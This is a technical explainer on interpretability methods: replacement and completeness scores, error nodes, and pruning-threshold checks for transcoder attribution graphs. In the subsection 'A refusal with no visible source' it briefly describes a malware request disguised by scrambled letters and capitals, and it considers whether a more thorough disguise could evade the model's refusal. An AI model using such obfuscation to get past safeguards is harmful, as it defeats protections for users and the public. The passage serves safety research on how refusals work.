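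Judging from the table, Ameisen and colleagues probably left nodes without inputs out of the average when calculating completeness scores. If they had counted these nodes as explained, the cross-layer graph would average 0.95 arrows per route, but every route needs at least one. Rounding could raise this average to about 1, but then nearly all the influence would have to pass straight from tokens and error nodes to the output without going through any feature.

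Newer open transcoders tend to score higher. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders and uses circuit-tracer to build the graphs. It reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for both GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and Llama-3.2 1B. The Llama transcoder has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in total. One example graph, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77.

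These figures don't show that the open transcoders are better than Anthropic's, because the models and prompts are different and the completeness scores may follow different conventions. A replacement score of 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 would imply four arrows per route if nodes without inputs are left out, or three if they count as explained. Ameisen and colleagues measured 2.3 for a cross-layer graph, which is closer to three. This weakly suggests that circuit-tracer counts such nodes as explained, but the figures are too rounded to settle it.

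Lindsey and colleagues also report scores for GPT-2, including 0.723 for a per-layer transcoder with a linear connection from its input to its output. They evaluated replacement scores on 260 prompts they had selected. GPT-2's internal values are unusually large at the first token, so they put an extra token at the start of each prompt and left it out of the attribution. Skipping this step could change the score of the same transcoder.

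Scores also depend on how many features are active. A transcoder that activates more features per token can usually reconstruct more, but it produces a larger graph that needs more pruning. Lindsey and colleagues found that, for a given final graph size, the best replacement score came from combining more active features with pruning. They advise training a transcoder with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the finished graph should have, then pruning down to that size. Unpruned scores favour the transcoder with more active features, so a fair comparison of two transcoders needs scores from pruned graphs of similar size, with removed features counted as error.

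In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) also use replacement and completeness scores to validate graphs of conversations, whose features describe whole turns instead of single tokens. They get these features from sparse autoencoders trained on the model's average internal state across each turn. Sparse autoencoders are similar to transcoders, but they reconstruct a model's internal state instead of imitating an MLP.

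The autoencoder has a normalised error of 0.097 on turn averages but 1.799 on individual tokens, where guessing zero every time would score 1. It describes the averages well and the individual tokens very badly, as expected from its training. A high score on a turn-level graph could therefore support a claim about a reply's tone or topic, but it would be little evidence of why the model produced a particular word.

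### What a low or high score supports

A low score is a good reason to distrust the graph. If the replacement score is 0.37, then 63 per cent of the influence on the output started in nodes that nobody can interpret, and a researcher shouldn't present the graph as an account of how the model got from the prompt to its answer. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores partly to flag prompts on which their method performs poorly. Trying a better transcoder or a different prompt is often more useful than studying a low-scoring graph more closely.

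When a score is low, the mechanism the researcher was looking for may still be in the model, inside the error nodes. Some visible paths can also still be right. In the toy graph, the route from T1 through F1 to L carries 38 per cent of the influence whatever R2 contains, and a researcher can still test that route with an experiment on the model. The score is a single total, so it can't show whether the error enters through one large node near the output or through many small ones scattered across the graph.

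Ameisen and colleagues say they find the scores a useful guide to progress in training transcoders but don't treat them as "fundamental quantities to be optimized". Later work by Draye and colleagues supports this caution. They tried training transcoders directly for a higher replacement score and got unstable, noisy results, so they train for low reconstruction error instead.

But reconstruction error is an imperfect substitute for the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues found that the two track each other closely within one type of transcoder but not between types. When they added linear connections to GPT-2's per-layer transcoders, reconstruction improved but replacement scores generally didn't. They suspect that these connections carry errors forward from earlier layers. The reconstruction measure counts everything the connections contribute, while the replacement score counts only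 the part that comes from features.

In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained one of these transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. The gap between the two models' predictions, measured by KL divergence, shrank from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model's predictions can therefore move closer to the original's while its graphs become slightly less complete.

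A high score means that little influence came from error nodes, but the features may still be hard to understand. If someone used the model's own neurons as features, with no threshold on their activity, the neurons would reproduce every MLP output exactly. Both scores would then be 1, but many of the nodes would be as hard to interpret as the original model. The formulas also don't use feature labels, so a researcher could swap all the labels in a graph without changing either score.

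A high score also doesn't show that the model computes its answer in the way the graph depicts. In the per-layer graph of the Copenhagen example, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph collapses these repeated steps. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model does work this way, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to it. Yet collapsing the steps shortens the paths, which tends to raise the replacement score.

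Larger dictionaries also improve the scores, with diminishing returns. But when Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, the largest dictionaries seemed to match the original slightly less well than smaller ones did.

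## Following a path that ends in an error node

Replacement and completeness scores describe a whole graph, but a published claim is usually about one chain in it, such as the one from "Digital" through "say DAG" to the output. That chain can be much better or worse explained than the graph around it, and a researcher can check this by working backwards through its nodes.

### Reading one chain

The procedure needs only the weights of the arrows into each node:

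1. Start at the output and list its largest inputs.
2. Ignoring signs, work out what share of the total input comes from error nodes. The rest is the node's explained share.
3. Move back to the next node in the chain and do the same, multiplying the explained shares along the way.
4. If error nodes supply most of a node's input, stop there and make no claim about what activated that node.

The list of connections in circuit-tracer's viewer is enough for a first look, but the shares should come from the unpruned graph, because pruning may have removed some error nodes.

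As an example, take the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, with invented numbers and one error node feeding each of the other nodes:

| Node | Inputs from features and tokens | Input from error | Influence on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Austin", the output | "say Austin" 0.50, "say a capital" 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.00 (its weight) |
| "say Austin" | "say a capital" 0.60, "Texas" 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
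| "say a capital" | the word "capital" 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| "Texas" | the word "Dallas" 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.175 |

This graph has a completeness score of 0.90 and a replacement score of 0.75, both higher than those of the cross-layer graph in the previous section. But a researcher would want to publish the claim that the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Along that chain, the explained share is 0.95 at the output and 0.95 at "say Austin", which multiply to 0.90. At "Texas" the share is 0.20, which lowers the product to 0.18.

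The "Texas" node decides the answer here, because "say a capital" would support Sacramento as much as Austin. When Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and boosted California ones in the real Gemma-2 2B, the model's top answer changed to Sacramento. Yet in the invented graph, "Texas" has only 7 per cent of the weight in the completeness average. Even if the transcoder explained the feature perfectly, completeness would rise only from 0.90 to 0.95.

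The researcher could still write that a Texas feature contributed to "Austin". The arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" is also real, but it accounts for only a fifth of the feature's input, which is too little to support the claim that the model got Texas from Dallas. Pruning could hide the problem completely. At a node threshold of 0.9, the published pseudocode would keep "Texas" but remove both the word "Dallas" and the error node, leaving the feature with no inputs.

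The product of explained shares is a guide to how far back the explanation of a chain is reliable. The share of the output that the chain supplies is a separate measure, the strength of the route, which here is 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.20, or 3.5 per cent. The product can be small even when no single node is badly explained, as in the ten-step chain in the previous section, so it makes sense to report both the product and the worst-explained node.

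Stopping at one half is a convention, but there is a reason for it. If error nodes supply more than half of a node's input and all push in the same direction, they outweigh all the visible inputs combined. But the error nodes may cancel each other out, so researchers should check the signed weights before they stop tracing a chain.

A smaller error share can matter just as much. In the transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained, a feature becomes active only when its total input passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 8, and a feature gets +7 from other features and +3 from error nodes. The other features account for 70 per cent of its input, but without the error nodes the total would be below the threshold and the feature would be inactive.

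A chain may break because a single feature is missing. This is more likely with per-layer transcoders, whose paths are longer, so a reasonable next step is to trace the same prompt with a cross-layer transcoder if one exists for the model.

### A refusal with no visible source

Ameisen and colleagues published an example where this procedure would stop as soon as it reached the words of the request. The prompt is a request to write malware, disguised by scrambling its letters and capitals, and the model refuses it. The graph has refusal-related features at the end of the prompt, where the assistant's turn begins, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. The researchers therefore couldn't trace the refusal features back to anything in the request.

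At least three explanations fit this graph. The model may have unscrambled the request and recognised it as harmful. It may have reacted to a few legible fragments, in which case a more thorough disguise might get past it. Or it may have reacted to the strange formatting, in which case it might also refuse a harmless request written the same way. These explanations have very different implications for the model's safety, and the graph doesn't show which is correct.

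Ameisen and colleagues find the failure unsurprising because the prompt is unlike the text the transcoder was trained on. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use circuit viewers to study attacks on models. People trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts on purpose, so error nodes may be most common in the graphs that safety researchers most want to read.

A transcoder's average reconstruction error gives a reader little reason to expect a prompt on which error nodes replace nearly all the features. For the largest transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained, the normalised error was about 11.5 per cent on the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

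### Noise or unlearned mechanism

An error node may contain features that the transcoder failed to learn, so a chain that ends in one may originate in a feature the graph doesn't show. If the node contained only noise, there would be nothing more to find there. Ameisen and colleagues think unlearned features account for part of the error, since their dictionaries are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might know.

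Much of the direct evidence dates from 2024 and concerns sparse autoencoders. By then, Marks and colleagues had built circuits from autoencoder features and represented the autoencoders' errors as separate nodes. Adding these nodes did not show what the errors contained.

Wes Gurnee tested whether the errors behave like noise. He replaced a model's internal state with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and found that this harmed next-token predictions more than a random change of the same size. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes this result and two follow-ups, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim. The follow-ups replaced the random change with one in the direction of the difference between two real internal states, and the reconstruction no longer did more harm than the change it was compared with.

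One way to reconcile these results is to suppose that a model is insensitive to most random directions but sensitive to those it uses, and that autoencoder errors lie partly along those it uses. The errors would then not be random, but also not unusually destructive.

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error they could predict from the internal state being reconstructed by the autoencoder. They used published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected internal states at about 247,000 token positions. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

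The regressions predicted about half of the error, though this ranged from 15 to 72 per cent depending on the autoencoder. Predicting only the size of the error was easier, with 70 to 95 per cent of the variance explained. Independent noise wouldn't be predictable. Engels and colleagues take the result to mean that the autoencoder mostly fails to learn large groups of directions in the model's internal state.

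The part of the error that the regressions couldn't predict, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, seems to be different from the predictable part. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, it stayed about the same size as autoencoders got wider with the number of active features fixed, while the predictable part shrank. Since wider autoencoders learn more features, Engels and colleagues infer that the features still to be learned are mainly in the predictable part.

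The researchers then trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on nonlinear error reconstructed its target less well, and its features were less interpretable. An alternative abstract of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a category of "introduced error", which would come from the autoencoder and have no counterpart in the model. But when the researchers inserted each part of the error into the model, both worsened its predictions in proportion to their size.

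An error node in an attribution graph may well be a similar mixture of unlearned features and artefacts, but the proportions could be quite different, because transcoders have a different task from autoencoders. So if an error node supplies 80 per cent of a feature's input, it doesn't follow that 40 per cent is missing mechanism.

Engels and colleagues also found that larger autoencoders mostly had trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones. If transcoders behave similarly, a bigger one might not fix a particular graph. It would reduce the error on the scrambled request, but that prompt would probably still be among the worst explained.

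A better method of choosing active features at the same layer reduced nonlinear error very slightly. Adding a linear function of earlier layers' autoencoder outputs reduced it more, so some of the error that looks unreadable at one layer can be recovered from features at earlier layers. Cross-layer transcoders also draw on earlier layers, which may be part of why they leave less unexplained than per-layer transcoders.

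A more recent research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), adds a reason not to judge an error's contents by its size. It describes a setting in the middle layers of models where a standard measure of reconstruction quality improves with scale while the reconstructions preserve less of the model's behaviour. The log attributes the inflated measure to changes in the variance of the model's internal states. It is an informal report on one setting, but it sensibly recommends checking what happens to the model's predictions before dismissing a small error.

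### Error influence as a predictor of mistakes

The influence of an error node might indicate that something has gone wrong, even if nobody can interpret the node. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as it solved problems step by step in writing. They tried to predict whether each step was correct from measurements of its attribution graph, including the influence of error nodes.

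They trained a per-layer transcoder for every MLP in the model and built the graphs with circuit-tracer. They took summary statistics from each graph, mostly after pruning it to around 80 per cent of total influence, and trained a classifier on them. The problems were Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems.

The classifier did better than every alternative tested on all three sets. For arithmetic, its AUROC was 92.47, which means it would give a randomly chosen incorrect step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one about 92% of the time. Guessing would score 50. The best alternative, which used only the model's output scores, reached 76.45.

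The statistics came in three families. Error nodes, which Zhao and colleagues also call residual stream nodes, contributed their total and mean influence to the family that describes nodes. The researchers then retrained the arithmetic classifier without each family in turn:

| Statistics used | AUROC | Correct steps wrongly flagged when catching 95% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All three families | 92.47 | 37.09% |
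| Without graph-wide counts and output probabilities | 89.62 | 44.54% |
| Without node influence and activation | 88.31 | 49.07% |
| Without the shape of the graph and its paths | 90.89 | 39.19% |

Removing the node family lowered the classifier's performance the most, but this doesn't establish that error nodes were responsible. The family also includes the average influence of all nodes, the strength of feature activations and the number of active features in each layer, any of which could explain the drop. Removing the family also leaves some information about errors, because the number of error nodes left after pruning belongs to the graph-wide counts. Measuring what error influence contributes would require retraining the classifier with only those two statistics removed.

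If the software calculates total error influence after pruning, a step whose error is spread over several small nodes could get a lower value than a step with the same amount of error in one large node.

The patterns also didn't transfer well between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of 57.04 on GSM8K, while the best alternative had 62.55. A level of error influence that accompanies mistakes in arithmetic may therefore not accompany them in word problems.

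Even on arithmetic, the classifier would raise many false alarms. Only 1.2 per cent of the steps were incorrect, so a thousand steps would contain about 12 mistakes. To catch 11 of them, the classifier would also flag about 370 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific instrument and say it requires too much computation for routine checking.

They also used the graphs to correct individual mistakes. In one problem, the model multiplied 7 by 14 when it should first have added 7 to the 14. The researchers found a strongly active multiplication feature in the last layer and set it to zero. The model then did the addition first and reached the right answer, 147. This worked because the feature had a recognisable meaning, from which the researchers could work out what to change and what should happen next. A researcher who reaches an error node has no such meaning on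 which to base a hypothesis.

### Why a fixed error can't respond to a change

The local replacement model is also limited in showing what would happen if part of the computation were different, because its errors are constants. The software records each error during the original run and adds back the same value however the features change.

The local replacement model therefore matches the original model only as long as nobody changes anything. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere. In the original model, an MLP calculates its whole output from its current input, so an earlier change can also alter the part that the transcoder missed.

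In the Dallas example, suppose the "Texas" feature has a total input of 10, with 2 from the word "Dallas" and 8 from the error node. If a researcher removes the "Dallas" contribution in the local replacement model, the input falls to 8, so "Dallas" appears to matter only a little.

The original model could behave very differently. Perhaps the error node contains an unlearned feature for cities in Texas, which "Dallas" activated. Without "Dallas", that feature would switch off too, and the input to "Texas" could fall to zero. Or the 8 might come from other words in the prompt and stay almost the same. An error node has no incoming arrows, so the graph looks the same in both cases. To find out which is true, the researcher has to change "Dallas" in the original model and measure the "Texas" feature again.

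## Checking whether a mechanism survives a different threshold

Checking the effect of a threshold is much easier than finding out what an error node contains. The researcher can prune the same graph again at another setting and see whether the mechanism is still there. Parekh found that such a comparison took 0.19 seconds, which added 5.5 per cent to the time needed to compute the graph. Some researchers still publish results from a single setting.

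### What published studies report

In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use pruned graphs to correct facts in a language model, such as who the current US president is. They build a graph for the old answer and pick out the features that survive pruning and are active on the last token of the subject's name. They then adjust what these features write into the model until it gives the new answer.

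The probe-prompting project, which groups features automatically, also starts from pruned graphs. The table compares both with three other studies:

| Study | Thresholds | Measure of the missing part | Settings compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Node about 0.8, edge about 0.98 | Both scores, but not for the hand-picked diagrams | Four on one prompt, plus plots over a range |
| Probe-prompting project | Node 0.8, edge 0.85 | Both scores, for the pruned graph and the chosen features | One pair used |
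| Liu and colleagues | Node 0.8, edge 0.98; for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.9 and 0.99 | None | One pair per model |
| *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* | Nodes with a relevance of at least 0.01; edges with 85% of the relevance between two layers | No error nodes, because it uses no transcoder | One in the main experiments |
| Parekh | Several pairs | Share of edge weight kept, but no error share | Up to 25 pairs |

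In the probe-prompting project, presenting only selected features lowered the replacement and completeness scores. Across five prompts, the pruned graphs averaged 0.70 for replacement and 0.90 for completeness, while the selected features averaged 0.54 and 0.83.

Liu and colleagues write that they chose the best-performing settings for each editing method. They may therefore have tried other thresholds, but they don't publish those results. It is also unclear how they applied the thresholds, because their main text describes a single cumulative threshold for the inputs to each node, while their appendix lists separate node and edge thresholds.

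The choice of threshold matters because one of the researchers' findings depends on counting the nodes that survive pruning. In 1,000 cases from CounterFact, a collection of facts paired with false alternatives, they found that about half of the nodes were on the last token of the prompt, and over 75 per cent were on either that token or the last token of the subject's name. They conclude that these two positions dominate the model's factual recall. But a looser threshold would let in many weak features, which would lower the combined share if they were spread over the other words. Repeating the count at a second threshold would measure any drop.

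After 1,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, the model gave the new answer every time, but this doesn't show that the mechanism would survive a different pruning threshold. The researchers had trained the selected features to produce that answer, and other features might have worked too. The pruning threshold could still affect when an edit applies, because the features in a new prompt's graph must overlap with the stored ones by more than 0.25.

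*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* tests some of its other choices. In 12 cases, the researchers compared the wrong token with different alternatives, and on average about 7.5 of the top ten contributing input tokens stayed the same. They also reran 21 cases with the model's reasoning mode on, and 16 kept the same diagnosis. Varying the pruning threshold would be a natural addition to these tests.

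The 85 per cent in that study applies separately to each pair of layers, and the attribution method doesn't keep total relevance constant from one layer to the next, so the figure isn't a share of the output either.

Researchers also select prompts, and a threshold check can't reveal what that selection leaves out. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, 17 to 41 per cent of failures met the conditions for analysis, depending on the benchmark. Such filters are reasonable, and both papers disclose them, but the method could still fail on most prompts even if every published mechanism survived every threshold.

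### One acronym at four thresholds

Ameisen and colleagues provide a direct comparison for another invented acronym. The prompt is "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". They publish the graph at four thresholds, and the last column below follows from their figures:

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness | Completeness lost per node removed since the row above |
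|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.0004 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.0016 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.0043 |

Removing the first 99 nodes lowers completeness by 0.04, while removing the last 28 lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. Completeness is already falling steeply at the default threshold, so a researcher who can manage 137 nodes instead of 55 gets a graph with considerably higher completeness.

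These scores count pruned nodes as error, so comparing them across thresholds also helps separate the effects of pruning from the transcoder's failures. The share of weighted input missing from view falls from 0.30 at the default threshold to 0.13 at 0.95. The remaining 0.13 includes both error nodes and whatever the looser threshold still prunes. So roughly 0.17 of the original 0.30, more than half, is pruned influence that a researcher could restore by loosening the threshold. This is an estimate because completeness averages over different nodes in each graph.

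The scores don't show which nodes disappeared. Because the ranking comes from the full graph, tightening the threshold removes only the lowest-ranked nodes, so the 27 nodes at 0.7 are all among the 55 at 0.8. Suppose a researcher wants to claim that the model takes the S from "Security". The researcher has to look for the features for that step in each graph. If they are among the 28 nodes removed between 0.8 and 0.7, the claim depends on the threshold, but if they remain at 0.7, it doesn't, at least over this range.

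### Crossing the node and edge thresholds

*CIRCUS*, Parekh's method, automates this kind of comparison for edges. It prunes one graph at several pairs of node and edge thresholds and gives each edge a stability score, the share of the resulting graphs that contain it. An edge in six graphs out of nine scores 0.67. Edges that appear in every graph form the core. The other edges that appear in at least half of the graphs are "contingent", and Parekh recommends reporting them as alternative pathways. The remaining edges count as noise.

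If each graph contains all the edges of the next smaller one, the core is just the smallest graph, and the comparison gives the same result as pruning once at the tightest setting. Parekh avoids this by combining a tight node threshold with a loose edge threshold in one graph and doing the reverse in another. A node threshold of 0.6 with an edge threshold of 0.99 keeps few nodes but most of the edges between them, while 0.9 with 0.95 keeps many nodes but fewer of their edges. An edge appears in both graphs only if it joins two influential nodes and stands out among many competing edges.

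Parekh tested the method on 50 prompts with Gemma-2 2B and 20 with Llama-3.2 1B. With nine crossed pairs, the average overlap between two graphs of the same prompt was 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama, where overlap is the number of edges in both graphs divided by the number in at least one. Two graphs of equal size with an overlap of 0.33 share half their edges.

A difference in size alone can also produce a low overlap. If a graph of 1,000 edges lies entirely inside a graph of 3,000, their overlap is 0.33, even though they don't conflict. The result therefore confirms that the choice of thresholds greatly changes which edges appear, but the graphs may still contain the same main mechanism.

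Crossing produced a new selection, because the core matched one of the nine graphs on only eight of the Gemma prompts and on none of the Llama prompts.

#### The core of 625 edges

The figures for the core and the contingent edges come from a separate analysis with only three settings. About 25,000 edges appeared in at least one graph. Of these, 625 (2.5 per cent) appeared in all three graphs, about 6,200 in two, and 73 per cent in only one.

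An appendix describes these three settings as nested, and the nested settings in the main text are 0.6/0.95, 0.8/0.98, and 0.9/0.99. If these are the same settings, the core is the tightest graph, and the 6,200 contingent edges are those added by the default settings. Nine in ten edges of a default graph would then disappear at 0.6/0.95. This is useful for seeing how quickly graphs shrink, but it doesn't measure how uncertain each edge is.

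Parekh also reports that the core retains 78 per cent of the influence and that the contingent edges carry 45 per cent. The two groups have no edges in common, so the percentages can't be shares of the same total.

Another result casts doubt on how the retained influence was calculated. The printed formula adds up the absolute weights of the selected edges and divides by the total for the full graph. As a baseline, Parekh drew the same number of edges at random from all the pruned graphs combined, which have about 40 times as many edges as the core. A random fortieth of the edges should hold about a fortieth of their weight on average, far below the core's 81 per cent in the nine-pair test on Gemma. Yet the core beat the random edges on only 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts. Either the program used a different formula, or the comparison used a different measure. Until this is resolved, neither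 the 78 nor the 45 per cent can safely be quoted as a share of the model's computation.

#### What the interventions add

The strongest evidence for *CIRCUS* comes from activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. Parekh took the activity of the core's nodes on one prompt, inserted it into a run on a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. The average results on 20 prompts were:

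| Nodes patched | Shift towards the other answer | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| All nodes from all the pruned graphs | 34.2 | 100% |
| Core | 19.4 | 57% |
| Same number of random nodes | 6.8 | 20% |
| Same number of nodes matched on influence | 1.6 | 5% |

The core clearly contains nodes that matter to the answer. But the result may not support the crossed thresholds, because the core differs from the matched nodes in the same way that Parekh lists for the three-setting analysis. If the core in this test also came from nested settings, the experiment supports pruning at a single tight threshold.

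The comparison with matched nodes is also hard to interpret. A tight threshold keeps the most influential nodes, so few of the others have similar influence. And if influence is a good guide to importance, nodes selected for their influence should do better than random ones.

An edge's stability only weakly predicted the approximate effect of switching something off, with a rank correlation of 0.29 (1 would be perfect agreement). With three settings, an edge can have only three stability scores, which makes a high correlation harder to reach. Even so, a stability score of 1 is far from proof that the model relies on an edge.

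An edge's stability is also closely tied to its influence. In a grid of 25 threshold pairs, the edges that survived every setting had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived only one. Since pruning removes the weakest edges first at any threshold, much of the stability score reflects the original ranking by influence. A group of weak features that matters only in combination would get a low score, and *CIRCUS* would label its edges as noise.

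Every graph in the comparison also has the same reconstruction errors, so an edge from a large error node could easily belong to the core. Parekh points out that the scores depend on the chosen settings and that the tests cover only short factual prompts on models of one to two billion parameters. Researchers can use *CIRCUS* to find out, with little computation, which edges in a particular graph depend on the exact thresholds, but its scores aren't probabilities that the edges are real.

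### Resampling the prompts

*CIRCUS* adapts stability selection, a statistical method that Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann published in 2010. The original method repeats a selection on random samples of the data and keeps whatever it selects consistently. Under certain conditions, it guarantees a limit on the number of false selections. Parekh varies the thresholds instead of the data and says this guarantee no longer applies.

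An edge can survive every threshold on the Dallas prompt and still be absent when the prompt names a city in another state, so surviving every threshold on one prompt isn't enough to support a claim about others.

*SCAN* gives some evidence of how much graphs vary between prompts. Liu and colleagues compared the features in the pruned graph of one CounterFact prompt with those for a rewording of the same fact and those for prompts outside the scope of the edit, which replace the subject with a similar one. On Qwen3-8B, the average overlap was 0.26 for the rewording and 0.30 for the other prompts, so the features selected from the whole graph depended more on the form of the sentence than on the fact.

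When the researchers kept only the features active on the last token of the subject's name, the overlap rose to 0.59 for rewordings and fell to 0.16 for the other prompts. The probe-prompting project found a comparable split between layers when it replaced the city and state in a prompt. About 80 to 92 per cent of features in early layers carried over, but at most half of those in late layers did. A claim about an early-layer feature for a word is therefore more likely to hold on similar prompts than a claim about a late-layer feature that promotes one answer.

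Bootstrapping is a simple way to check whether an edge's average effect depends on a few prompts. The researcher first builds a graph for each prompt in a set. They then draw the same number of prompts from the set at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the edge's average signed weight. They repeat the draw a thousand times and check how often the average changes sign.

Suppose an edge has a weight of +0.2 on nine prompts and −1.5 on a tenth. The average is +0.03, so the edge appears to promote its target slightly. But if we resample ten prompts with replacement, about 26 per cent of draws include the tenth prompt at least twice, which makes the average negative. The researcher shouldn't report a general positive effect, even though the edge is positive on nine of the ten prompts. The better next step is to find out why the tenth prompt differs.

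The weights should come from the unpruned graphs, because in pruned graphs an edge just below the threshold would count as zero, and the result would again depend on the choice of threshold. If a feature is inactive on a prompt, zero is the correct weight for its outgoing edges.

Bootstrapping works best when the prompts are similar enough that a feature plays the same role in each. But resampling a narrow set of prompts doesn't show how the model handles prompts outside it. For example, resampling 20 questions about US state capitals gives no information about how the model recalls the capitals of countries.

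### Running a sweep

Each node enters the graph at a single threshold, which is the cumulative share of influence at its place in the ranking. A chain is complete only when its lowest-ranked node is included, so a researcher can find the threshold at which the whole chain appears by calculating that node's threshold, without redrawing the graph.

The invented graph for the Dallas prompt shows why this is worth doing. In that graph, the word "Dallas" supplies a fifth of the input to "Texas", and an error node supplies the rest. The published pseudocode gives the following results for the node cut:

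| Node threshold | Nodes that enter | What the graph appears to show |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | The word "capital", "say a capital" | The request for a capital leads to "Austin" |
| 0.9 | "say Austin", "Texas" | A Texas feature with no source helps to select Austin |
| 0.95 | The error node behind "Texas" | "Texas" depends on something unreadable |
| 0.99 | The word "Dallas", two more error nodes | "Dallas" also contributes to "Texas", but only weakly |

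A researcher who stopped at a threshold of 0.8 would miss the role of the state. One who stopped at 0.9 would see "Texas" without its source and might assume the source was "Dallas". The full chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin appears only at 0.99, where the graph also contains the error node that makes the first step doubtful.

For a real graph, the following sweep covers both thresholds:

1. Write down the claim as a chain before starting, with the feature numbers, token positions and expected sign of each arrow. Otherwise it is easy to accept a similar feature as a replacement when the original disappears.
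2. Save the unpruned graph and note any cap on the number of features.
3. Calculate the threshold at which each node in the chain enters.
4. Prune at node thresholds of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, with the edge threshold at 0.98. Then add two crossed pairs, 0.6 with 0.99 and 0.9 with 0.95.
5. For each graph, record the number of nodes, the completeness score with pruned nodes counted as error, and which links of the chain are present.
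6. In the looser graphs, examine the new inputs to each node in the chain, especially those with the opposite sign.
7. Repeat the sweep on several similar prompts if the claim is about more than one.

The crossed pairs are useful because arrows behave less predictably than nodes. Loosening the node threshold adds nodes, and competition from their arrows can push an existing arrow below the edge threshold. If an arrow disappears this way, the researcher should compare its original weight with those of the other inputs to the same node before deciding it is unimportant.

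Step 6 often matters most because a looser graph may contain evidence against the researcher's interpretation, whereas a tighter one can only confirm that the main route is large. If a group of suppressing features appears at 0.95 and nearly cancels the main arrow's effect, the original diagram was misleading even though its chain survived every setting.

### What to claim from the result

If the whole chain appears at every setting and the looser graphs add no strong competing inputs, the researcher can write that the chain is one of the main routes in the graph and doesn't depend on the exact threshold. The researcher still has to intervene on the model to test whether it relies on that route.

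If the chain appears at the default threshold but breaks at 0.7, it may still be worth publishing, along with the threshold where it breaks and the first node to drop out. A necessary step can have low influence, as "Texas" does in the invented graph, so a break at a tight threshold isn't evidence that the mechanism is wrong.

A chain that appears only at 0.95 or above is better treated as a hypothesis, because a loosely pruned graph contains many weak routes, and a researcher who searches them for a plausible mechanism will often find one. Writing down the expected chain before searching gives some protection against this.

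Researchers should check claims that something is absent against the least pruned graph available. If no feature for "National" appears at 0.8, the researcher can write only that none passed the threshold. To claim that the word has little direct effect, the researcher should add up its influence in the unpruned graph and check that the error nodes are small. Even then, the word could act through the attention patterns.

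## Omissions that neither score counts

A standard attribution graph can leave out a word that affects the output through the attention patterns, whatever the threshold. The replacement and completeness scores don't reflect this omission because only influence from error nodes lowers them, and a frozen attention pattern is a fixed multiplier inside the weights of the arrows rather than a node. A graph can therefore score close to 1 and keep its main chain at every threshold while missing the step that determined the answer.

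### Which word the model copied, but not why

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued it with "Sally". In the graph, features for the word "Sally" lead directly to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. This path is obvious from the prompt, and it doesn't explain why the model copied "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad", which a researcher would want to know.

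Earlier work on much smaller models had already found much of the answer. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own pattern of reading from earlier tokens. Some, called induction heads, attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Here the current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed the first "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might count as a regression on this prompt.

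Their other example is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B. The graph attributes this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model picked 1945. The researchers had to investigate further to find three features that seem to mark the correct option in such questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial part.

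A reader can spot this gap by asking which words of the prompt would change the answer. If the question had been about the American Civil War, for example, the right answer would have been C. When a word that would change the answer has almost no influence in the graph, and the main arrow only carries a token from one position to another, the deciding step is probably in the attention patterns. Suppressing features may not reveal that step, because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed in their interventions too.

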